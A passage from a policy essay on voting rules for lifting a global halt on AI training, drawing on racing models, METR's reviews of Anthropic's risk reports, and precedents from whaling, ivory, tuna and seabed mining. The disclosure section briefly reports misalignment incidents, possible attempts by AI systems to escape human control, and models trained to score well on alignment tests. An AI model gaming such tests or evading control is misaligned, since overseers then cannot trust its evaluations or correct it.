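or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the safety level. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
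|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In the model, every team loses everything in a disaster, including the team that caused it. Five bitter rivals still run a disaster risk of at least 70 per cent, because losing the race is as bad for them as a disaster and each precaution makes losing more likely.

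More enmity raises the risk in every column. Adding teams usually raises it too, but Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

A less intuitive result is that teams are safest when they don't know how they compare. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that sees a rival just behind it. This is a problem for compute-weighted voting, because the weights would publicly rank states by hardware. But states also need information to check that rivals are obeying the halt, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine trust. Their result is a weak reason to stop counting chips, though it is a better reason to worry when two states have nearly equal capability.

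The model doesn't include the option of keeping a halt in place, so it describes how carefully states would train after a yes vote, not how they would vote. One compute-rich state's caution also wouldn't be enough once everyone could train. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

#### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

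Katzke and Futerman think that states can escape this problem. Their argument starts from the racers' own assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

If AI could give a state a decisive advantage, a rival that saw that state's project nearing completion would have reason to attack its data centres before it was too late. The rival could keep pace by stealing the research if security were poor, but good security would make an attack more tempting. An AI could provide a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would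 survive an American victory.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *t* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*t*, and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so a state should hold back if *t* is above one in nine. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But the threshold depends on the payoffs, and it would rise to two in three if holding back together were worth only 2.5.

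A vote makes the choice even simpler, because a yes allows everyone to train. A state with enough votes to decide would compare 10 with 1 and keep the halt, no matter how many chips it had. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing is against a state's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

This is the most persuasive argument that powerful states would be careful, but it assumes that both states have the same payoffs. A leading state confident of winning might prefer a race to the halt, and would then vote to resume. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so a state can't use their argument to decide when the risk has fallen far enough to resume.

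In 2024, they expected states to accept a ban more easily because civilian industry would not yet depend on a superintelligence project. That much optimism about separating such a project from the rest of the economy would be unreasonable in 2026. AI companies' revenue now depends heavily on frontier models, which would make a halt on training harder to keep.

### How much patience a lead buys

The racing model supports the claim that a state with a large lead can be careful and still win. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team.

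The second team can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will not overtake if *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e* and still come first. When enmity (*e*) is 1, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent with a lead (Δ) of 0.8 and 80 per cent with a lead of 0.2.

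But a larger lead also makes resuming more attractive. At an enmity of 1, the leader's expected gain from a race equals its lead. If it valued the halt at 0.6, it would vote against resuming with a lead of 0.2 and for resuming with a lead of 0.8. With the larger lead, it would train more carefully than a leader under pressure, but it would also start a race with a one-in-five chance of disaster instead of waiting. Its rival, which gets nothing from losing, would have preferred the halt.

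The moratorium loosely fits this pattern. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer deliverable weapons than it claimed, was the first to resume testing. The United States had held off for nearly three years, but it resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union did. Even a state with a large lead may hold back only while its rival does.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar in individuals. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it built up a risk that the player alone would bear. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The paper concluded that unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, and that a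 taste for risk alone could not explain them. A game between two people is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that bearing the risk yourself may not be enough to make you careful when a rival is catching up.

A leader may also come to see its lead as part of what keeps AI safe. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's defence of the company, in which he argues that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. He agrees that Anthropic could have better handled its earlier comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The company had dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility and points to decisions that cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model.

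Those delays show that a leader will sometimes give up some of its lead for safety. But anyone who believes safety depends on staying ahead has a reason never to use up the lead. A government could easily reason the same way and believe that voting to resume while still ahead was responsible.

### What the people who know most disclose

Developers of frontier AI know things about it that outsiders don't. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had an unusual chance to compare what one developer knew with what that developer told the public.

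Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July, raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

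Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review but did neither.

In November METR published two more documents, this time after seeing extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the accompanying assessment found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

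Most of the evidence behind that estimate is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

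*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Still, a voter who read only the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than the company's own researchers did.

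On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in its amended S-1, a filing for its sale of shares, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both reviews, so they don't suggest that the company was hiding a disaster. But METR was less reassured than Anthropic about how well the evidence supported that conclusion and how close the company was to a warning level. In May, METR (2026) similarly judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A reviewer whose job is to look for weaknesses will tend to find them, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that self-interest affected the company's judgement.

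Insiders also lack good measurements, so better access would not have settled everything. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of misalignment incidents, which shows that knowing about a danger can make a developer more careful.

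#### From a company to a state

This evidence applies only partly to governments. The United States' knowledge advantage comes mostly from its companies, so without its own independent testers, the US government would depend on information from the firms with the most to gain from a yes vote. It would also have a stronger excuse for secrecy than a company has. Anthropic withheld evidence that could help competitors, and the government could classify the same evidence because it might help China. Foreign governments might then have to rely on American assurances when they vote, without even an outside evaluator like METR to tell them how much they had not seen.

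A government also has advantages over a company. It could order every developer to open its records, compare the results and employ reviewers who own no shares in any developer. It doesn't face quarterly pressure to sell models, though it would have a financial interest in sales if it took the equity stakes that Bessent has sought. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, so its record may be better than a less open developer's.

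The knowledge gap could also narrow during a halt. Outside researchers would have time to study existing models while nobody trained larger ones, and countries with few chips could build up expertise, as Britain already has. A compute-rich state that wanted other governments to trust its judgement could show them the evidence.

### What caution would justify

Even if all four claims were true and the state with the most chips were the most careful voter, a right to block resumption would be enough to make its caution effective. It would need the power to resume alone only if other states wanted to wait and it did not, and then it would no longer be the most careful. An argument from caution can therefore support a veto but not a right to decide alone.

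The risk of hosting an accident supports a state's more limited right to refuse dangerous training on its own territory. Lifting a halt wouldn't remove that right, because it would permit training without requiring it. To justify blocking training in other countries, a state would have to point to the harm it could suffer from abroad. States without chips can make the same argument about a global catastrophe, so it gives compute-rich states no special claim.

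Having the most power to lose, or a comfortable lead, makes a state careful only if it trusts the inspections and is not so sure of winning a race that it prefers one. These conditions could change between votes. They are a reason to let such a state block a restart when it wants to wait, but not to assume it will want to.

Knowledge is the only one of the four that could justify overruling more cautious voters, because they might be cautious out of ignorance. It gives compute-rich states a right to be heard, since other voters would be guessing without their evidence. But if other governments can check that evidence, they can judge it themselves and don't need to defer. If they can't check it, they can't tell whether a compute-rich state wants to resume because of what it knows or because of what it would gain.

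## How did states vote on lifting other bans when they stood to profit?

States that stood to profit from lifting a ban have usually voted to lift it. Whether they succeeded depended on the voting rule and on how many votes belonged to states with nothing to gain. Governments' decisions about whales, ivory, tuna and the deep seabed are a better guide to voting than the nuclear test moratorium, which any of its three members could end without a vote.

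### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission has kept a ban in force for forty years against the wishes of the countries that profit from whaling. Each member has one vote, and changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, according to a Fisheries and Oceans Canada report on the 1979 meeting. A proposed ban failed in 1981, with 16 votes to eight and three abstentions (Reuters, 1981). A ban passed on 23 July 1982 by 25 votes to seven, with five abstentions, and would have failed if at least two of its supporters had voted against it.

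The countries with a stake in whaling were almost exactly the ones that opposed the whaling ban. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* lists eight countries that still had whaling industries: Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru, Brazil and Spain. All except Spain voted against the ban, and no other country did.

The anti-whaling side had grown since 1981. Ten more states took part in the 1982 vote than in the previous one, and many of the newcomers had never hunted whales commercially. Governments and campaigners who opposed whaling had encouraged them to join.

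The International Whaling Commission banned all commercial whaling even though its Scientific Committee, which advised on each whale population separately, had not recommended a ban covering all of them. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season, but still allowed whalers to take 7,072 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere in 1982/83. Under the same amendments, an assessment was due by 1990 at the latest, after which the commission would consider new limits based on the "best scientific advice".

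This clause set a date for the review but didn't specify what finding would end the ban. By default, the limits stayed at zero until three-quarters of the voters agreed on something else.

The International Whaling Commission has never lifted its ban on commercial whaling. Its Scientific Committee developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales hunters could safely take, and in 1993 the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned because the commission had ignored its unanimous advice on the method. The commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to set a commercial limit. Members couldn't agree on inspections, and many opposed whaling no matter how many whales there were. Judged by whale stocks alone, the ban on hunting the most plentiful minke populations looks like needless delay. People who think killing whales is wrong would disagree, because their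 objection doesn't depend on the size of the population.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Ban commercial whaling | 16 | 8 | 67% | 75% |
| 1982 | Ban commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 78% | 75% |
| 2006 | Declare the ban no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 51% | Simple majority |
| 2018 | Japan's plan to allow commercial whaling again | 27 | 41 | 40% | 75% |
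| 2024 | Reaffirm support for the ban | 37 | 12 | 76% | Simple majority |

The whaling states came closest to lifting the ban in 2006, when a narrow majority passed a resolution calling it "no longer necessary" (quoted in Herro, *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*). The resolution had no legal effect. Lifting the ban would have required the support of 49 of the same 65 voters. If a simple majority had been enough, commercial whaling might have resumed that year, although some governments may have been more willing to support a symbolic statement than the hunt itself.

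In 2010 members discussed a compromise that would have allowed limited whaling for ten years in exchange for tighter control, but it collapsed without a vote. Japan's 2018 plan lost by 27 votes to 41, with two abstentions, as One Green Planet reported. Russia, which abstained, said it did not want to deepen the split in the commission.

The latest attempt failed in autumn 2026 at a meeting in Hobart, Australia. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a resolution to reopen the way to commercial whaling, with Palau and other small states as co-sponsors. The sponsors withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026). The three-quarters rule protects whatever is already in force, so it also hindered the opponents of whaling at that meeting. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports that a proposed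 sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which its supporters have sought since the 1990s, again fell short.

#### Aid and recruited members

Many of the states that voted with Japan in 2018 had no whaling industry. They included Caribbean and Pacific island states, several African countries, Cambodia, and landlocked Laos. Critics have long accused Japan of recruiting such members and paying for their votes with aid.

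There is some direct evidence that Japan used aid to win votes on whaling. Atherton Martin, a minister in Dominica, resigned in 2000 after his government sided with Japan against a whale sanctuary in the South Pacific, and he blamed pressure over aid. In 2001 Masayuki Komatsu, a senior official in Japan's Fisheries Agency, told Australian television that Japan used diplomacy and promises of development aid to win support. Japan's government denied buying votes and pointed out that it also gave aid to countries that opposed whaling.

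Aid and votes can be correlated even when the donor isn't buying votes. Donors tend to help friendly governments, and small states that depend on fishing may sincerely oppose a rule that bans the use of a natural resource however abundant it is. The fishing explanation is less convincing for Laos, which is landlocked. Japan's opponents had also brought new members into the commission to win the 1982 vote, though encouraging a like-minded state to join is different from paying a state to change its position.

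The three-quarters requirement made recruiting countries a very difficult way to lift the ban. With 32 states firmly opposed, as in 2006, Japan's side would have needed 96 votes. It had 33, so it would have had to recruit another 63 countries. The other side needed only 12 votes to keep the ban against those 33. Under a compute-weighted vote, recruiting countries without data centres would add no votes.

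#### Ways around the ban

The losing states had several ways to keep whaling. One was to object in time, which under the convention exempts a member from a new limit. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records objections by Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs, so the ban doesn't bind them.

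Japan then used another exemption, for scientific research. In its report for 1998, the International Whaling Commission recorded that Norway was hunting minke whales commercially under its objection while Japan was taking them under special permits. In 2014 Australia won a case against Japan's Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice.

Iceland did not object to the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling in 1982. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. The Dutch Treaty Database lists the protests of other members, including Mexico, which refused to recognise Iceland as a party. A state could exempt itself from a halt on AI training in the same way, by leaving and rejoining, unless the terms of the halt ruled out reservations.

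Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission (IWC), and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, so its departure both prolonged the harm and moved it. Japan has since expanded its hunt and no longer has a vote. When members reaffirmed the ban in Lima in 2024, Norway voted against and Iceland abstained, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

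The International Whaling Commission can't force anyone to comply, but Mongabay (2026) reports that only Japan, Norway and Iceland have whaled commercially since the late 1980s. Demand for whale products was already falling before the ban, which made it easier for other countries' whaling industries to close, whereas demand for AI is rising.

### Ivory

States with ivory stockpiles have twice persuaded other governments to relax a ban on the ivory trade. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) gives each member one vote, and changing a species' protection requires two-thirds of the votes cast. In 1989 members voted 76 to 11 to end international trade in ivory, because poaching had destroyed much of Africa's elephant population.

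Several southern African countries with healthier herds entered reservations that exempted them from the ban. The reservations made little practical difference because Japan and the other main buyers had accepted the ban, which left these countries with hardly anyone to sell to.

Ivory from elephants that had died naturally kept accumulating in government stores. Save the Elephants' *Researchers Suggest ‘Legalization Trial’ Escalates Elephant Poaching* describes the argument that selling it would reward governments that had protected their herds, and that a large supply of legal ivory would lower the price and drive poachers out of business. In 1997 members approved a single sale by Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe, which went ahead in 1999. Japan bought nearly 50 tonnes for about $5 million.

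In 2007 members agreed by consensus on the terms of a second sale, with South Africa as a fourth seller. In return, the sellers agreed to make no new proposals for nine years after the sale. According to The Guardian's *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching, study shows* (2016), China and Japan paid $15 million in 2008 for 107 tonnes, or about $140 a kilogram. Discover's *Elephant-Lovers Worry About Controversial Ivory Auctions in Africa* noted at the time that the two rounds of sales were the only ones CITES had allowed since the ban, and that some conservation groups expected poachers to pass off their ivory as stock from the auctions.

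Not every government that owned ivory wanted to sell it. Kenya opposed the trade, and in 2016 it burned about 105 tonnes of ivory, almost as much as the four sellers had sold in 2008. Kenya also had a financial interest in keeping the ban, because it earns a great deal from tourists who come to see live elephants.

#### Did the second sale increase poaching?

Solomon Hsiang of the University of California, Berkeley, and Nitin Sekar of Princeton University tried to measure the effect of the 2008 sale. They used counts of elephant carcasses from sites across Africa, where field workers record whether poachers killed each animal. Because the sale happened once and its announcement was unexpected, a sudden change in poaching at that time could be its effect.

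NBER's *Did a Legal Ivory Sale Increase Smuggling and Poaching?* reports that production of illegal ivory rose by an estimated 66 per cent after the sale, and that seizures of ivory leaving African countries rose from 4.8 to 8.4 per country each year. The World Bank explains that, in theory, legal ivory should push prices down, but it may also give smugglers cover and make buying ivory respectable, which would increase demand.

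In *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group*, CITES's own advisers on monitoring elephant killings and ivory seizures disputed Hsiang and Sekar's finding. The two researchers replied that they had never called the sale the only cause of the rise in poaching.

The sale happened only once, and incomes in China were growing quickly in the same years, so a study can't fully separate the sale's effect from that of other changes. Hsiang and Sekar's result is a good reason to expect harm from another sale, but it doesn't settle how much harm the 2008 sale did. Governments decided on the sale in 2007, the main study of its effects appeared in 2016, and specialists still disagreed about those effects afterward. Raising the limit on AI training a little to see what happens would probably lead to similar arguments about the evidence.

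Other governments became much less willing to allow sales. In 2016 Namibia's proposal for renewed trade lost by 73 votes to 27 and Zimbabwe's by 80 to 21. Christopher Alden of the London School of Economics called the arguments for more sales self-serving, in remarks that Save the Elephants reproduces. In 2019 another request from southern African states lost by 101 votes to 23, and governments in the region said they might reconsider their membership of CITES. They stayed, and they would not have had a legal buyer if they had left.

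### Atlantic bluefin tuna

Among these cases, states with a stake had the most control in the bluefin tuna fishery, which supports both sides of the argument about AI. Its members voted on how high to set a catch limit, never on a complete ban of their own. A halt on AI training would probably also end with a vote on how high to set a limit.

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets an annual catch limit for bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Each member has one vote, but members usually decide by consensus, and a member can exempt itself from a limit by objecting to it. Most governments that take an interest in bluefin have fleets that catch it or consumers who eat it. The European Union, which votes as a single member, had about 57 per cent of the permitted catch in 2007.

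| Fishing year | What ICCAT's scientists advised (tonnes) | Limit that members set (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 15,000 | 29,500 |
| 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 |
| 2010 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 13,500 |
| 2020 | Up to 36,000 | 36,000 |

For 2007, members set a catch limit about twice what their scientists had advised, and the fleets exceeded it. The scientists later estimated the real catch at about 61,000 tonnes. In 2008 an independent panel that ICCAT had appointed reported that the management of the fishery was widely regarded as an international disgrace.

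These states overfished even though a collapse of the tuna stock would have hurt their own fleets and canneries first, while countries that did not fish would have lost almost nothing. They did so because each fleet kept the whole value of any extra tuna it caught but shared the damage with every other fleet.

In October 2009 Monaco asked CITES to ban international trade in the species, which would have cut off Japan, the buyer of most of the catch. ICCAT's scientists judged that the stock had probably fallen below 15 per cent of its unfished size. A month later ICCAT members cut the limit for 2010 to 13,500 tonnes, the first in this period to fall within the scientists' range.

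In March 2010 CITES members rejected Monaco's proposal by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions. Japan led the opposition. The European Union's version, which would have delayed the ban, lost by 72 votes to 43. The EU thus voted to stop the trade despite having the largest share of the catch, though its governments had argued about it for months and the delay would have lessened the ban's impact.

After defeating the ban, the fishing states kept the catch limit low, though they could have gone back to high limits. They set it at 12,900 tonnes for 2011 and kept it below 13,500 until 2014. Good spawning years and a higher minimum size for landed fish helped the stock grow strongly. Members then raised the limit in steps, to 36,000 tonnes in 2020, within the range their scientists supported. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least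 concern", although the separate western stock was still far below its 1970s level.

In 2022 ICCAT also adopted a formula that converts measurements of the stock into a catch limit. The formula set the limit at 40,570 tonnes a year for 2023 to 2025. Members had to accept it before they knew what limits it would give in later years, so they had less opportunity to haggle over each number.

Governments with a stake eventually listened to scientists, accepted several years of low limits and raised them slowly, which supporters of compute-weighted votes can cite in their favour. But the governments did this only after the stock was visibly damaged and they faced the threat that another organisation would end the trade. Both pressures peaked in the same autumn, so it is hard to say which mattered more. A state deciding whether to resume AI training might face neither a visible warning nor an outside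 body that could overrule it.

### Seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority comes closest to building financial stakes into its voting rule. It governs mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, where lumps of rock called nodules contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. There is no formal moratorium, but the Authority has never authorised commercial mining because, after years of negotiation, it has not finished the Mining Code, the rules that would allow it.

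The Authority's Council has 36 members. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), an unofficial text of the treaty that set up the present system, divides the seats as follows:

- four for large consumers or importers of the minerals;
- four for states from among the eight largest investors in seabed activities;
- four for major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land;
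- six for developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries;
- eighteen for a fair geographical spread.

Each of the first three groups votes as a chamber, and the developing states in the last two groups form a fourth. An ordinary decision of substance needs two-thirds of the Council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three investor states can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

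Investors have even more protection once the Council has a mining plan to consider. A commission of experts reviews each plan. If the commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of its members vote to reject it, including a majority in every chamber. When all members vote, two of the four investor states can block the rejection of a plan even if the other 34 members want to reject it. If the Council doesn't decide within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved automatically.

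Adopting the Mining Code requires consensus, so any Council member can delay it. But the treaty limits what a member can gain by delaying. A state whose company wants to mine may demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan under the treaty's general principles.

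Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, made this demand in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. Members disagreed about whether the wording obliged them to approve a plan or only to consider one. They did not have to settle the question, because the company did not file an application with the Authority.

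#### Who wants to wait

Scientists know little about life on the deep seabed, and more than 900 marine scientists and policy experts have signed a call to pause deep-sea mining. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries, about a quarter of the Authority's members, had asked for a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) names Britain, Brazil and Mexico among them. The Authority has meanwhile issued 31 contracts for exploration.

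A state's stake in mining does not reliably predict its position. Nauru and Tonga, which sponsor mining companies, have pressed for progress, and China argues that the Council should stop adding to the standards it wants in place before the first applications. Yet France and Germany, which won Council seats in July as major investors, have both called for a halt. Public research bodies have done most of their exploration, so they lose less from a delay than a company with shareholders would.

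Some of the states that want to wait also have money at stake. Chile, the world's largest copper producer, holds one of the exporters' seats and supports a pause. Its caution may be sincere, but seabed copper would compete with its own mines. The treaty gave seats to both exporters and investors, which let their opposing interests check each other. Allotting votes by chip count would not create this balance, because no state would get votes for standing to lose from AI.

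#### The American route

The United States does not belong to the Authority. Its government signed the 1994 agreement after negotiators had met most of its objections, and the Senate has been the obstacle since then. Forethought's suggestion that the United States stayed out because developing countries would not accept weighted voting is therefore doubtful. The treaty reserves a consumer seat for the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States. Italy won a consumer seat in July and has promised to give it to the United States if it joins.

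In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up seabed mining under a 1980 American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company's American subsidiary then applied under that law instead of applying to the Authority. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) reports that the Authority's Council then ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and that the company's subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga took the Authority to an international tribunal. In July 2026 the tribunal issued provisional orders requiring the Authority to explain to the companies the procedure behind its inquiry, and requiring both sides not to make the dispute worse.

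Other members have struggled to respond. At the July meeting they reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining in international waters, but they could not agree to ask the tribunal whether bypassing the Authority was legal. Some worried about the wording of the questions, and others about isolating one country. The Council also extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract during the inquiry, though many governments stressed that the extension was not a judgment on the company's compliance.

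In September conservation groups sued over the US government's certification that The Metals Company's exploration application met the law's requirements, the first such certification under Trump (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13 per cent that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Later that month the government awarded its first leases for seabed exploration in American waters, which the Authority does not govern. A private company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever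 Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

Talks on the Mining Code will continue into 2027, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). A veteran delegate told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that mining without internationally agreed rules "can no longer be ruled out".

### Stake, quotas and exits compared

| Case | Rule | Did states with a stake vote to loosen? | Result | How dissatisfied states reacted |
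|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | One vote each, three-quarters | Nearly all did | The ban has held since 1986 | Objections, research permits, exit |
| Ivory | One vote each, two-thirds | Owners of ivory disagreed | Two sales, then refusals | Reservations, threats to leave |
| Bluefin tuna | One vote each, usually consensus | Yes until 2009, then they cut the limit | Overfishing, then recovery | Monaco turned to CITES |
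| Seabed mining | Reserved seats, chambers that can block | They disagreed | No mining authorised by late 2026 | Lawsuits and a separate American route |

A state's economic stake predicted its vote best when it had an industry to protect and little to gain from the ban, as whaling states such as Japan did in 1982. It was a poor predictor when the state had interests on both sides, as Kenya did with ivory and tourism. The United States would resemble Kenya more than Japan, since ending a halt on AI training could enrich its companies but also end a lead the country might prefer to preserve.

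High voting thresholds prevented bans from being lifted early only where the ban stayed in place by default. The whaling commission needed a three-quarters majority to end its ban and never got close. The Seabed Authority also has a high threshold, but for mining plans the large majority is needed to reject an application. Under a similar rule for AI, supporters of a halt would need a large majority to block a company each time it wanted to train a bigger model.

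The two ivory sales show that a proposal can meet a high voting threshold if it asks for little. The sellers asked to sell a fixed stock once, and in 2007 they also offered not to propose further sales for nine years. A compute-rich state might win votes more easily for one supervised training run than for a general resumption. Approving a single run could be a sensible way to limit the risk, or it could be a step towards ending the halt gradually.

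States that lost these votes rarely left at once. Norway stayed in the whaling commission under its objection to the ban, Japan remained for more than thirty years after the ban took effect, and the ivory sellers never left CITES. A state that leaves loses its influence over later votes, and it may gain little if other countries control the market. When Japan did leave, it no longer depended on foreign buyers, because it could hunt in its own waters and sell the meat at home.

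A state that left an AI halt would be in a position more like Japan's than Botswana's if it already had the chips and enough customers. It would still need new hardware eventually, and most countries would depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands for it, much as the ivory sellers depended on Japan. The United States has more influence over those suppliers than any other country does. The whaling and seabed cases support one argument for weighted votes, that powerful states will look for a way around decisions they dislike. They also suggest that a state may do so slowly, and that a ban can remain useful afterward.

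### Where the comparison with AI fails

In all four organisations, states without a financial stake could cast votes that counted. In the whaling and ivory cases, they heavily outnumbered the states that wanted to sell, so only a minority of votes came from states with a conflict of interest. Weighting votes by compute would give those states the large majority instead. If votes on the 1982 whaling ban had been weighted by commercial whale catch, all the votes for the ban would have come from Spain. These cases are therefore good evidence of what interested states want, but only weak evidence of what happens when those states can decide alone.

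The tuna fishery comes closest to an exception, because its main fishing states made the decisions together. But no single government could set the limit, and a higher limit did not give one fishing country power over the others, as being first to build superintelligence might.

The votes also concerned somewhat different questions. Much of the opposition to whaling was moral, so evidence that minke whales were plentiful could not have overcome it. Some opposition to AI training may also be moral. People who think nobody should build superintelligence at all would not change their minds if a safety test succeeded, so a halt could outlast the danger that justified it.

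Mistakes about whales, elephants and tuna can often be reversed. Governments allowed bluefin to be overfished for years, saw the stock shrink and still had time to let it recover. Damage to the deep seabed is harder to reverse, because nodules take millions of years to grow and the animals that live on them can't return without them. But a mining company would damage one area at a time, and governments could stop it before it reached the next. If a training run ended in a loss of control, governments might have no chance to prevent further damage.

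Scientists could also measure most of what governments disputed. They surveyed whales, recorded elephant carcasses and estimated the number of young tuna entering the stock. Members who set the 2007 tuna limit at twice the recommended level could not hide the difference, and campaigners used it against them. There is no comparable measure of the risk from AI, so a state that voted to resume training too early could more easily claim that its decision followed the science.

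## Should a state with a stake in the result abstain?

A state that would gain from resuming AI training should have a say in how much risk the world accepts, but its vote is poor evidence that training is safe. Lawyers deal with this problem through the principle that no one should judge their own case, which appears in the sixth-century code of the Roman emperor Justinian. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke used it against a college of physicians that claimed the power to fine and imprison doctors who practised without its licence, and that would apparently have kept part of the fines.

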